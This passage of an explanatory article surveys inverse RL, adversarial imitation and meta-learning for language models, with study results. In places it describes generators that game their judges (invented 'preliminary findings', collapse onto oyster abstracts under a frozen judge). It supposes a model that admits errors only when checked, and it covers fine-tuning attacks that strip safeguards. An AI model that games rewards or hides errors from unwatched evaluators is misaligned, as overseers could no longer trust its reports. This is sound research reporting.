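Some of the mathematics came from language processing. Ziebart and colleagues describe their model as an extension of conditional random fields, a 2001 method for labeling sequences such as the words in a sentence. J. Andrew Bagnell, a co-author, also worked on DAgger, which also drew on a sequence-labeling method.

### A discriminator in place of a reward

Zhang and colleagues identify heavy computation as a major drawback of most IRL algorithms, which have to solve a complete RL problem every time the estimated reward changes. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) questioned the need to recover a reward when the goal is only a policy. They proved that running IRL and then RL amounts to looking for a policy that takes each action in each state about as often as the expert does, and they proposed training a policy to do that directly.

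Matching the frequencies exactly would be a mistake with limited data, because the policy could then never do anything missing from the demonstrations. The method, known as GAIL, instead measures the difference with a second network called a discriminator. This idea came from generative adversarial networks, which had produced realistic images. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner. The two networks train against each other on the objective

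$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert and the last term rewards the policy for varying its actions. For the policy, this works like RL with a reward of $-\log(1-D(s,a))$.

Suppose the expert closes the gripper in a certain state three times as often as the learner. A perfect discriminator then assigns a probability of $3/(3+1) = 0.75$ that this action came from the expert, and the learner receives a reward of about 1.39 for it. If the learner closes the gripper three times as often as the expert, the probability is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29. Training alternates between small policy changes and discriminator updates, without solving a full RL problem between updates. Ho and Ermon reported large improvements over earlier methods on complex simulated control tasks.

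When the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action, so every action earns a reward of 0.69. Like Ng and Russell's zero reward, this constant doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. By then the discriminator has trained the learner, but it can't train another robot, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count GAIL as IRL. In 2017, Justin Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial IRL (AIRL), which changed the discriminator's design to recover a reusable reward.

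### The adversarial loop on text

For a language model, the loop usually works like this:

1. The generator, which is the model in training, writes several answers to a prompt. It may reason at length before each one.
2. The judge, a second language model, trains on a mixture of reference answers and generated ones. It learns to estimate the probability that an answer is a reference.
3. Each generated answer receives this probability as its reward.
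4. An RL algorithm such as GRPO makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.
5. The generator writes new answers, and the judge trains again.

At first, the judge may recognize generated answers by their length. Once the generator writes answers of the right length, the judge has to use another difference, and eventually it may have to rely on whether the answer is correct. But the generator may also learn a trick that the judge doesn't detect.

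This descent is documented, since the two main language studies described below both cite GAIL and AIRL as the basis of their methods. Stefano Ermon co-wrote both the GAIL and DPO papers.

A generator that perfectly reproduced the reference answers would satisfy both this objective and SFT's, but the two can behave very differently when the references contain only final answers. SFT trains the model to produce the answer directly, whereas RL lets it try different lines of reasoning and reinforces those that lead to good answers.

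### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL) learns from experts' written reasoning as well as their answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested it on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), difficult multiple-choice questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). People wrote the mathematics demonstrations, while language models wrote the others and doctors checked the medical ones.

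A judge trained only to separate expert text from generated text may learn just the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore counted a generated solution as good when its final answer matched the expert's, and as bad otherwise. They also created bad examples in the expert's style by inserting errors into the demonstrations. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 31% without the comparison of final answers and 56% with it.

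They compared a "sparse" reward, with one score at the end of the solution, with an "interval" reward every 15 tokens and a "dense" reward for every token. These are average accuracies for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.1% | 49.7% | 70.8% |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.6% | 49.1% | 71.2% |
| R-AIRL, dense | 64.2% | 45.6% | 71.2% |
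| RL with automatic answer checks | 88.0% | 53.0% | 74.6% |

The sparse version beat SFT in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but its wins outside mathematics were all under 2 points, within the margin of error. RL with an automatic check beat R-AIRL in all nine.

Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as working without an external verifier, but on tasks with a short, definite answer, comparing the model's answer with the expert's does the same job. This comparison produced a large gain, so the experiments provide little evidence about tasks without such an answer.

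The learned reward is useful after training. In one test, a model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and the reward model picked the best, which raised accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from a model whose accuracy had fallen to 38.4% during training with the dense reward. This brought it to only 55.7%, compared with 70.1% for SFT. The same model trained with the sparse reward had a more representative gain, from 85.8% to 88.8%.

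A reward for each step can also help locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues took correct mathematics solutions, changed one number or arithmetic sign, and looked for the sharpest fall in reward. With the interval reward, which covers 15 tokens at once, the best model came within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The dense reward provides better evidence, since the same model came within one token 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the reward models had trained on the same kinds of artificial error, so they may be worse at finding the mistakes that language models make on their own.

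### Learning from final answers alone

Other methods need no written reasoning. In RARO, which Locke Cai and colleagues introduced in November 2025, one model both generates answers and judges them. As judge, it compares a generated answer with a reference and chooses a winner or calls a tie. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) reports that RARO's accuracy stayed below that of RL with automatic checks.

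Bou and colleagues used a separate judge, which could be much larger than the generator and read only the question and the final answer. They tested this on three tasks that a program could check, but did not use those checks in training: multiplying four-digit numbers, combining given numbers to reach a target in a small program, and working out a molecule's formula from a text description of its structure.

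| Training | Multiplication | Number puzzle | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the reference answers | 0.5% | 44.9% | 94.5% |
| RL with automatic checks | 93.8% | 85.8% | 67.9% |
| RL with a smaller judge | 86.1% | 71.8% | 77.3% |
| RL with a larger judge | 94.9% | 87.8% | 81.6% |

SFT failed at multiplication because the reference answers gave only the product, so the model had no intermediate steps to learn from. In chemistry, where reasoning may matter less, SFT easily beat every form of RL.

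The larger judges matched or beat the automatic checks, although Bou and colleagues gave the judge-based runs more training steps. The larger judges may have done well because an automatic check gives every wrong answer the same score. If all the attempts at a problem are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal from the check, but a judge can still give a nearly right answer a higher score. On the number puzzle, training with smaller judges stalled or got worse.

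Their last experiment used a task with no correct answer. A 32-billion-parameter model received the title of a US National Institutes of Health grant and had to write a convincing abstract for it, with a 235-billion-parameter model as the judge. People with or studying for a biomedical doctorate then compared a real abstract with a generated one. They mistook the generated abstract for the real one 55% of the time after training, compared with 44% before training and 21 to 37% for three leading commercial models. A panel of five language models made this mistake 35% of the time with the trained model's abstracts and at most 4% of the time with those from the other systems.

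However, a hypothesis can look real without being good. The trained model learned to support its hypotheses with "preliminary findings", but it had received only a title, so it must have invented them. Similarly, people approved of the simulated hand's behavior because it appeared to grasp an object. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the generator and the judge.

### Versions without a separate judge

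Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) in January 2024. It removes the separate judge. In each round, the model answers every prompt in an SFT dataset. It then trains with a loss like DPO's, which treats the dataset's answer as preferred and the model's own as rejected. The previous version of the model serves as the reference.

Once the model's answers are indistinguishable from the dataset's, the model can improve only with a better dataset. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) explicitly connects this kind of self-play to adversarial imitation in its title.

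In 2015, Markus Wulfmeier and two colleagues combined maximum-entropy IRL with deep neural networks. In 2024, he led a study that applied IRL to language models, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It added a term to the SFT loss that connects the model's scores at successive tokens. The method can train on a fixed dataset, so it doesn't need the judge or have to keep generating new answers.

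### When a learned reward is worth the trouble

The best argument for IRL is that good examples often exist where automatic checks don't. A laboratory may have hundreds of well-designed experiments but no formula for what makes them good. IRL can also teach a model to reason toward answers whose authors never wrote down their reasoning. The learned reward may be useful beyond training that model. Fanconi and colleagues used their reward models to choose among another model's solutions, sometimes on a dataset the reward model had not been trained on, and accuracy rose in all 18 combinations they tried.

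SFT is far simpler, though, and the chemistry result suggests trying it first. Adversarial training is also unstable. With R-AIRL's dense reward, the learned reward could rise while accuracy did not. In the grant experiment, the generator repeatedly learned to produce features that misled the judge, until the judge learned to detect them.

Freezing the judge makes the problem worse. Bou and colleagues used a frozen Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare each generated research abstract with a real one, and the judge was told that the real ones were biomedical. The reward climbed steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge kept training, the generator produced varied biomedical abstracts. Christiano and colleagues used the same remedy when they collected new comparisons throughout training, but the new training data for Bou and colleagues'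 judge requires no human time.

The evidence so far is strongest for tasks with definite answers, where automatic checks would have worked anyway. For open-ended writing, the evidence shows that a model can learn to resemble good examples, but this resemblance is useful only if the judge can also detect false or empty content.

### Reading values from behavior

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, an idea known as revealed preference. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes IRL as related to this idea but extended to long sequences of decisions. Ambiguity about the reward is a much bigger problem when IRL is used to find out what a person or a language model values than when it is used for imitation. Abbeel and Ng's car could drive well with the wrong reward, but finding out a driver's motives requires the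 right one.

Skalse and Abate (2024) describe a second difficulty in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inferring a reward requires an assumption about how behavior follows from it, and no simple assumption fully captures people. If someone keeps smoking, an algorithm that assumes people choose perfectly will infer that the person values smoking more than health. An algorithm that allows for addiction may infer from the same behavior that the person values health more. In the extreme case, an agent that always maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that always minimizes the negative of that reward.

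IRL also returns a reward whether or not the agent has any goals, because every policy has some reward that fits it. So finding a reward that explains a language model's answers is not evidence that the model pursues it.

Suppose a model always admits its mistakes during testing. A reward for honesty would explain this, and so would a reward for approval from evaluators who can check the work and dislike finding errors the model hid. More tests of the same kind can't separate the two explanations. The evaluators would have to give the model work it has no reason to think anyone will check, and find out some other way whether it still admits its mistakes.

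## 2021 to 2026: meta-learning as a way to train language models

Inferring a separate reward for every task or person takes a lot of data. In meta-learning, an outer loop trains on many tasks so that an inner loop can learn a new one from only a few examples. GPT-3 gained this kind of ability as a by-product of predicting ordinary text. Since 2021, researchers have also deliberately added an outer loop to language model training.

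### A reward model that adapts to a new task

PEBBLE, a 2021 method for training simulated robots from comparisons, needed 25,000 of them to teach an arm to open a drawer. No person would answer so many questions, so a program did. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used MAML to reduce the number. Their reward model has weights $\psi$ and predicts people's choices between clips with the Bradley–Terry formula. If $D_i$ contains comparisons from an earlier task $i$ and $L$ is the prediction loss, the outer loop solves

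$$\min_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla L(\psi, D_i),\; D_i\big).$$

For a new task, the inner loop adapts the reward model by taking gradient steps on a few comparisons, and an ordinary RL algorithm then trains a policy on the adapted reward. Hejna and Sadigh applied meta-learning only to the reward model because they expected a policy to be much harder to adapt.

They meta-trained on 10 Meta-World tasks and tested on six others. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's comparisons, their method solved almost all of the tasks nearly every time, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which started from the same weights and continued training as comparisons arrived. The full method instead went back to the starting weights each time new comparisons arrived and adapted again to all the comparisons so far. Fine-tuning usually beat PEBBLE but not the full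 method.

A program also answered the questions in these tests, and a twentieth of 25,000 questions is still 1,250. People trained policies for four tasks, including closing a window and moving an arm to a hidden target. The software chose questions on which its reward models disagreed, but people often could not answer them because the two clips looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh let them skip such questions and added more randomly chosen ones. PEBBLE could not learn to close the window from human answers, but it made some progress on closing a door, which a robot can do by slamming its arm into the door. The meta-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, so experience of earlier tasks can also hinder learning.

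Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka arm. When the arm had to reach a target, it stopped about 6 centimeters away on average, compared with 10 to 13 centimeters with policies trained using PEBBLE.

### One user as one task

*FSPO*, short for few-shot preference optimization (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), applied the same idea to language models. Ordinary preference training pools everyone's choices. If half the users want short film reviews and half want long ones, the labels cancel out and the model learns neither preference. FSPO instead treats each user as a separate task.

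In the inner loop, the model reads a few of a user's past comparisons in its prompt, without changing its weights. The outer loop trains the model to prefer the answer that the same user chose in a comparison not included in the prompt. The outer loop uses DPO or IPO, a variant of DPO that pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of enlarging it without limit. Eight comparisons can distinguish at most $2^8 = 256$ kinds of user, so the model has to learn which differences between people matter.

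| | Robots, 2022 | Language models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | One manipulation skill | One user |
| Inner loop | Gradient steps on the reward model | Reading comparisons in the prompt |
| Outer loop | Predict choices well after those steps | Predict the user's choice in a new comparison |
| Source of meta-training labels | The true reward of each earlier task | A language model playing each user |
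| Use of the result | RL trains a separate policy | The same model writes the answer |

Few datasets contain many choices from each of many people, so Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million comparisons from varied, invented users. They took the idea of varying the users from robotics, citing domain randomization, in which engineers vary a simulator's friction, lighting and other properties so widely that the real world resembles one more variation.

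The invented users also had to be consistent. If a description didn't mention diet, the labeling model might choose vegan cakes in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. Singh and colleagues added the missing details until the choices became stable. The entropy of repeated labels, which would be 0.69 for a coin flip, fell from 0.64 to 0.13.

In their largest test, a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions for invented users it had not met in training, drawn from a set of 1,500. A language model judged the answers from each user's point of view:

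| Method | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| User's comparisons in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Preference training without personalization | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, writing a description of the user first | 90.3% |
| Original model with the user's true description | 90.9% |

The last two rows are almost equal, so the model could infer most of what it needed to know about these users from their choices. But the judge resembled the program that had labeled the training data, which probably helped. When 50 real people judged answers to 11 questions, they preferred FSPO's answers in 68% of comparisons with the original model and 72% of comparisons with a model fine-tuned on the varied answers in the dataset. This study did not test the original model with each person's comparisons in its prompt, so it does not show how much of the improvement required meta-learning.

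The two methods match closely, but there is no documented direct link between them. Singh and colleagues cite RL² for the general design and do not cite Hejna and Sadigh. The missing citation is weak evidence that the methods were developed independently, because both groups were at Stanford and Hejna had worked on preference learning for robots with Chelsea Finn, a supervisor of FSPO.

### Practice at learning from examples

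The first deliberate attempts to meta-train language models came soon after GPT-3. For *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) collected 142 language datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions and recognizing paraphrases. At each training step, they put 16 solved examples from one dataset in the prompt, added a new input, and trained the model to predict its answer. A language model gets the same kind of practice unintentionally when it trains on a web page that lists vocabulary.

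In MetaICL, the inner loop is in-context learning, and the outer objective is the loss on the last answer. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) distinguishes methods that specify how a model should use its examples, as MAML does with a gradient step, from in-context learning, which does not. MetaICL specifies the training objective, but the model still learns its own way of using the examples.

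Min and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 770 million weights. These are average scores on 26 small datasets after meta-training on 61 larger ones:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| In-context learning without meta-training | 38.2 |
| Training on the same 61 datasets, no examples in the prompt | 35.6 |
| MetaICL | 43.3 |
| Fine-tuning on each new task's 16 examples | 46.4 |
| Meta-training, then fine-tuning on the 16 examples | 52.0 |

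Meta-training improved in-context learning, but changing the weights still worked better. A second version, which predicted the input from the answer instead of the answer from the input, scored 49.1 and beat fine-tuning without meta-training. Using varied datasets for meta-training also helped. The first version scored 45.6 with 13 datasets of many kinds, but only 38.8 with 13 that all concerned sentiment, topics or hate speech, which was barely better than without any meta-training.

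### Correcting one fact

An outer loop can also train a model to accept corrections. Suppose a model trained in 2019 answers that Theresa May is the British prime minister, and its developer wants to change the answer to Boris Johnson. Fine-tuning on this one example tends to overfit. The model may then give the wrong answer to "Who is the UK PM?" or change its answers to unrelated questions.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, introduced MEND, which trains small networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient into a better update. The inner loop is one such edit. The outer loop minimizes

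$$c\,L_{\text{edit}} + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{before}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{after}}),$$

where $L_{\text{edit}}$ is the edited model's loss on a rephrased version of the question, the divergence is on an unrelated question, and $c$ sets the balance between them.

A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and columns has a gradient with 100 million entries, too many for a small network to process. For one token, that gradient is the product of two lists of 10,000 numbers, so MEND transforms the lists instead. The original model's weights stay fixed during meta-training, which also avoids second derivatives. Mitchell and colleagues reported that MEND was the only method that could effectively edit models with more than 10 billion weights, and that training it took less than a day on one GPU.

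Once trained, MEND is very fast. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND made 10,000 edits to a 6-billion-weight model in 98 seconds, while ROME, which solves a separate optimization problem for each edit, took over 12 hours. These figures don't measure how well the edits worked. Researchers still use MEND for comparison, as in *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026).

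### Training on a text while reading it

In December 2025, *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) returned to an inner loop like MAML's, which changes the model's own weights, but used it to process long texts with less computation. A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one, so long texts take a lot of computation. Comparing it only with a fixed window of recent tokens takes less, but loses everything older. The new method kept the window and stored older information in the weights by continuing to train the model on the text it was processing.

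Their model reads in blocks of about 1,000 tokens. Let $\ell_i(W)$ be the average next-token loss on block $i$ with weights $W$. The inner loop takes one gradient step after each block, and the outer loop chooses the starting weights $W_0$:

$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_i(W_{i-1}), \qquad \min_{W_0} \sum_i \ell_i(W_{i-1}).$$

The loss on each block is computed with weights that have not yet trained on that block, so the model can reduce the total loss only by learning things from earlier blocks that help with later ones. A text of 128,000 tokens requires about 128 updates. To keep training stable and limit computation, Tandon and colleagues updated only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network.

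They name MAML as perhaps the most relevant earlier work on learning to learn. The main difference is that MAML's inner loop learns from a whole dataset, so its outer loop needs many datasets, while in their method any long text can serve as a task.

An older technique called dynamic evaluation also updates a model while it reads, but starts from ordinary pretraining. Tandon and colleagues compared the two methods on a transformer with no attention, which could use only the latest token to predict the next. Updating this model as it read helped only slightly after ordinary pretraining, but with meta-trained starting weights, it did almost as well as a model with full attention. This is the clearest evidence that the outer loop caused the improvement.

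In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model with an 8,000-token window had a lower loss than a model with full attention on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it processed the text 2.7 times as fast. Most of its advantage came from early tokens, and its loss was already lower before its first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that its weights could specialize in the current block of text because later updates would prepare them for the text that followed. If so, part of the gain comes from training the model to be updated later, and is present before the model has learned anything from the text.

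The weights kept what helps to predict the rest of a book, but they also lost details, so the model could not reliably look up one sentence from it. When the model had to find a number hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, it succeeded 86% of the time with full attention and 5% of the time with the new method.

### Making a model hard to retrain

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. Reversing a sign in MAML's objective gives a possible defense. The developer looks for weights that are useful as they are but remain bad at a harmful task after someone tries to train them for it:

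$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{harm}}\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big).$$

The inner loop is the attacker's fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets how much the developer gives up to resist it.

Two models can be equally harmless now and differ greatly in how easily they become harmful. Suppose a harmful skill works when the product of two weights, $u$ and $v$, equals 1, and its loss is $\frac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$. Both models have $u = 0$, but $v$ is 1 in one and 0.1 in the other. The attacker takes one gradient step with a step size of 0.5, which changes $u$ to $0.5v$ and leaves $v$ alone:

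| | $v = 1$ | $v = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before the attack | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product $uv$ after one step | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Loss after one step | 0.125 | 0.495 |

The two models would perform the same in a test of the published weights, but the second learns the skill far more slowly. An attacker who used a step 100 times as large would still bring the second model's loss down to 0.125 as well.

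Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed this defense in 2022 and called the resulting systems self-destructing models. Eric Mitchell and Chelsea Finn, who had worked on MEND, were co-authors. The team trained a small language model to identify people's professions from short biographies while resisting fine-tuning to identify their gender. The method largely blocked gender identification without harming the model's ability to identify professions. In 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues extended the approach to much larger models. Their outer loop simulated a range of fine-tuning attacks, and they reported that the resulting safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

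In later tests, other researchers found that changes to the attack, such as different fine-tuning settings, could remove much of the protection. The toy example suggests that this happens because the outer loop slows learning for the attacks it simulates, and a real attacker can try others. The technique can make misuse harder, but the published results don't support relying on it as a permanent barrier.

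### Spending the first attempt on information

A language model agent can often try a task again after failing. Ordinary RL rewards each attempt separately, so it does not teach the agent to use the first attempt to prepare for the second.

Suppose an agent has two attempts to find a file. There is a 40% chance that the file is in folder A and a 20% chance for each of B, C and D. In one attempt, the agent can either open one folder or read an index, which names the right folder but uses up the attempt. The last column gives a success on the second attempt a value of 0.6 instead of 1:

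| Strategy | Success on first attempt | Success within two | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open A both times | 40% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Open A, then B if that fails | 40% | 60% | 0.52 |
| Read the index, then open the right folder | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

RL on single attempts teaches the agent to open A, because reading the index brings no reward in the same attempt. Under an objective that covers both attempts, reading the index scores higher as long as a later success is worth more than half as much as an immediate one.

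Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, used an objective of this kind in a method called LaMer. Each trial contains up to three attempts at the same task and ends early if one succeeds. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt along with a record of the failure. This is the inner loop, and it changes no weights. The outer loop updates the weights by RL to maximize

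$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3\right],$$

where $R_n$ is the reward for attempt $n$ and $\gamma$ is usually 0.6. It also trains the model to write better reflections, by rewarding each one according to the result of the next attempt.

Jiang and colleagues tested LaMer with a 4-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, on MineSweeper, where the player has to work out which cells hide mines, and on the simulated shopping site WebShop. The table compares it with the strongest of four ordinary RL methods:

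| | RL, first attempt | RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

On MineSweeper and WebShop, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better within three attempts, which is consistent with trading some early success for information. The original model, prompted to reflect between attempts without any training, scored only 9.8% on MineSweeper.

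LaMer's advantage over RL extended to types of household task that were missing from training. On tasks that involved cooling an object, LaMer succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for RL. The reflections may matter more than the record of what happened, since LaMer did better on MineSweeper with only reflections in the prompt (80.5%) than with both.

LaMer and RL trained on the same number of attempts per update, but LaMer took about twice as long because each of its attempts can start only after the previous one ends.

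Jiang and colleagues' method builds on RL², which they cite for their formulation. They reuse its central idea of adding up rewards across episodes in the same environment, but replace the recurrent network's hidden state with text in the prompt.

### Learning an opponent's habits

An opponent can be another thing to find out about. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained agents to play several games in a row against an opponent with a fixed strategy that the agent had to work out for itself. They rewarded each game by how much it improved on the one before. With $R_0 = 0$, the rewards over $N$ games add up to

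$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(R_n - R_{n-1}) = R_N,$$

so only the last game counts. In practice, the match is approximate because the training also discounts later games. In the file example, this objective without discounting would value the index at 1.0 and the next best strategy at 0.6, a much larger gap than before.

In tic-tac-toe, the training opponents included programs that searched ahead, repeated certain patterns or moved at random. In Kuhn poker, a simplified form of poker, they ranged from cautious to aggressive. Yang and colleagues compared each result only with others against the same opponent, because otherwise a mediocre game against a weak player could look better than a good one against a strong player.

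| Final success rate | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Sokoban | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary RL | 41.4% | 65.6% | 71.9% | 79.7% |
| LaMer | 60.2% | 59.4% | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| MAGE | 67.2% | 65.6% | 77.3% | 100% |

MAGE and ordinary RL both reached what Yang and colleagues give as the theoretical maximum at poker. MAGE also drew every game of tic-tac-toe against a stronger search program not used in its training.

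LaMer did worse than ordinary RL in three of these four columns, although Jiang and colleagues had found it clearly better on Sokoban and WebShop. The two groups used the same base model, but only Yang and colleagues let it reason before acting. The advantage of training across attempts may therefore depend on details of the setup.

### Long reasoning as a series of attempts

Yuxiao Qu and colleagues applied meta-RL within a single answer in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). A model that reasons at length about a mathematics problem may try one approach, abandon it and try another. Qu and colleagues treated the stages of this reasoning as episodes and added a reward for how much each stage raised the chance of a correct answer.

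Suppose a model would be right 30% of the time if it had to answer after the first stage, 30% after the second and 70% after the third. The second stage gets no extra reward and the third gets 0.4. A reward based only on the final answer would give all three stages the same reward. Training can estimate these chances from repeated completions, as *VinePPO* does.

Qu and colleagues reported that their method was more accurate and used tokens more efficiently than RL on final answers alone. But the model gets no new information from outside while it reasons, which Jiang and colleagues identify as the main difference from their own work. A model solving an equation can learn only from its own calculations, while one playing MineSweeper also learns from each cell it uncovers.

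### Why explicit meta-learning spread less than RLHF

Developers routinely train language models on human preferences, while explicit meta-learning remains mostly a research method. One reason is that meta-learning can require second derivatives, which slow training. Tandon and colleagues' method took 3.4 times as long to train as a standard transformer on sequences of 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of its pretraining. The software that makes attention fast does not support second derivatives. Jiang and colleagues also judged that a gradient-based inner loop might require too much computation for language models.

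Even for small policies, the inner loop can take up much of the training time. *From Trajectories to Instructions* (Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi, 2026) trained agents to follow instructions in a simple grid world and replaced MAML's inner loop with an adjustment computed from the written instruction. On one task, this reduced the time per training round from 25 seconds to 10, partly because the agent no longer needed practice runs before adapting.

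The compute MAML requires can explain why it is rare in language modeling, but not why developers did not more widely adopt methods that need less compute. Most of the methods above avoid second derivatives. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) describes in-context learning as reducing meta-learning to ordinary supervised learning, since a model trained on sequences of examples needs no separate inner procedure. MetaICL's meta-training took only four and a half hours on eight GPUs.

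Data for meta-learning is harder to get than data for RLHF. RLHF can pool comparisons from many prompts and labelers, but meta-learning needs many distinct tasks, with several examples of each. MetaICL gained almost nothing from 13 similar datasets, and FSPO had to rely on synthetic users. Treating every long text as a task solves this problem for reading, but not for learning what a particular person wants.

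The strongest reason is probably that plain pretraining already provides much of the benefit. Min and colleagues found that GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and no meta-training, scored 48.6 on the 26 small datasets. Their best meta-trained model, about an eighth of the size, scored 49.1. Developers were already building larger models for other reasons, which also improved in-context learning. Pretraining did not make RLHF unnecessary in the same way, because a model that predicts text well still has to learn which of its possible answers people want.

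Explicit meta-learning can therefore help most where ordinary training gives a model little practice at adapting. Learning from its own failed attempts may be one such case. On MineSweeper, two more attempts raised the success rate by 3 percentage points for the best ordinary RL method and by 30 for LaMer.
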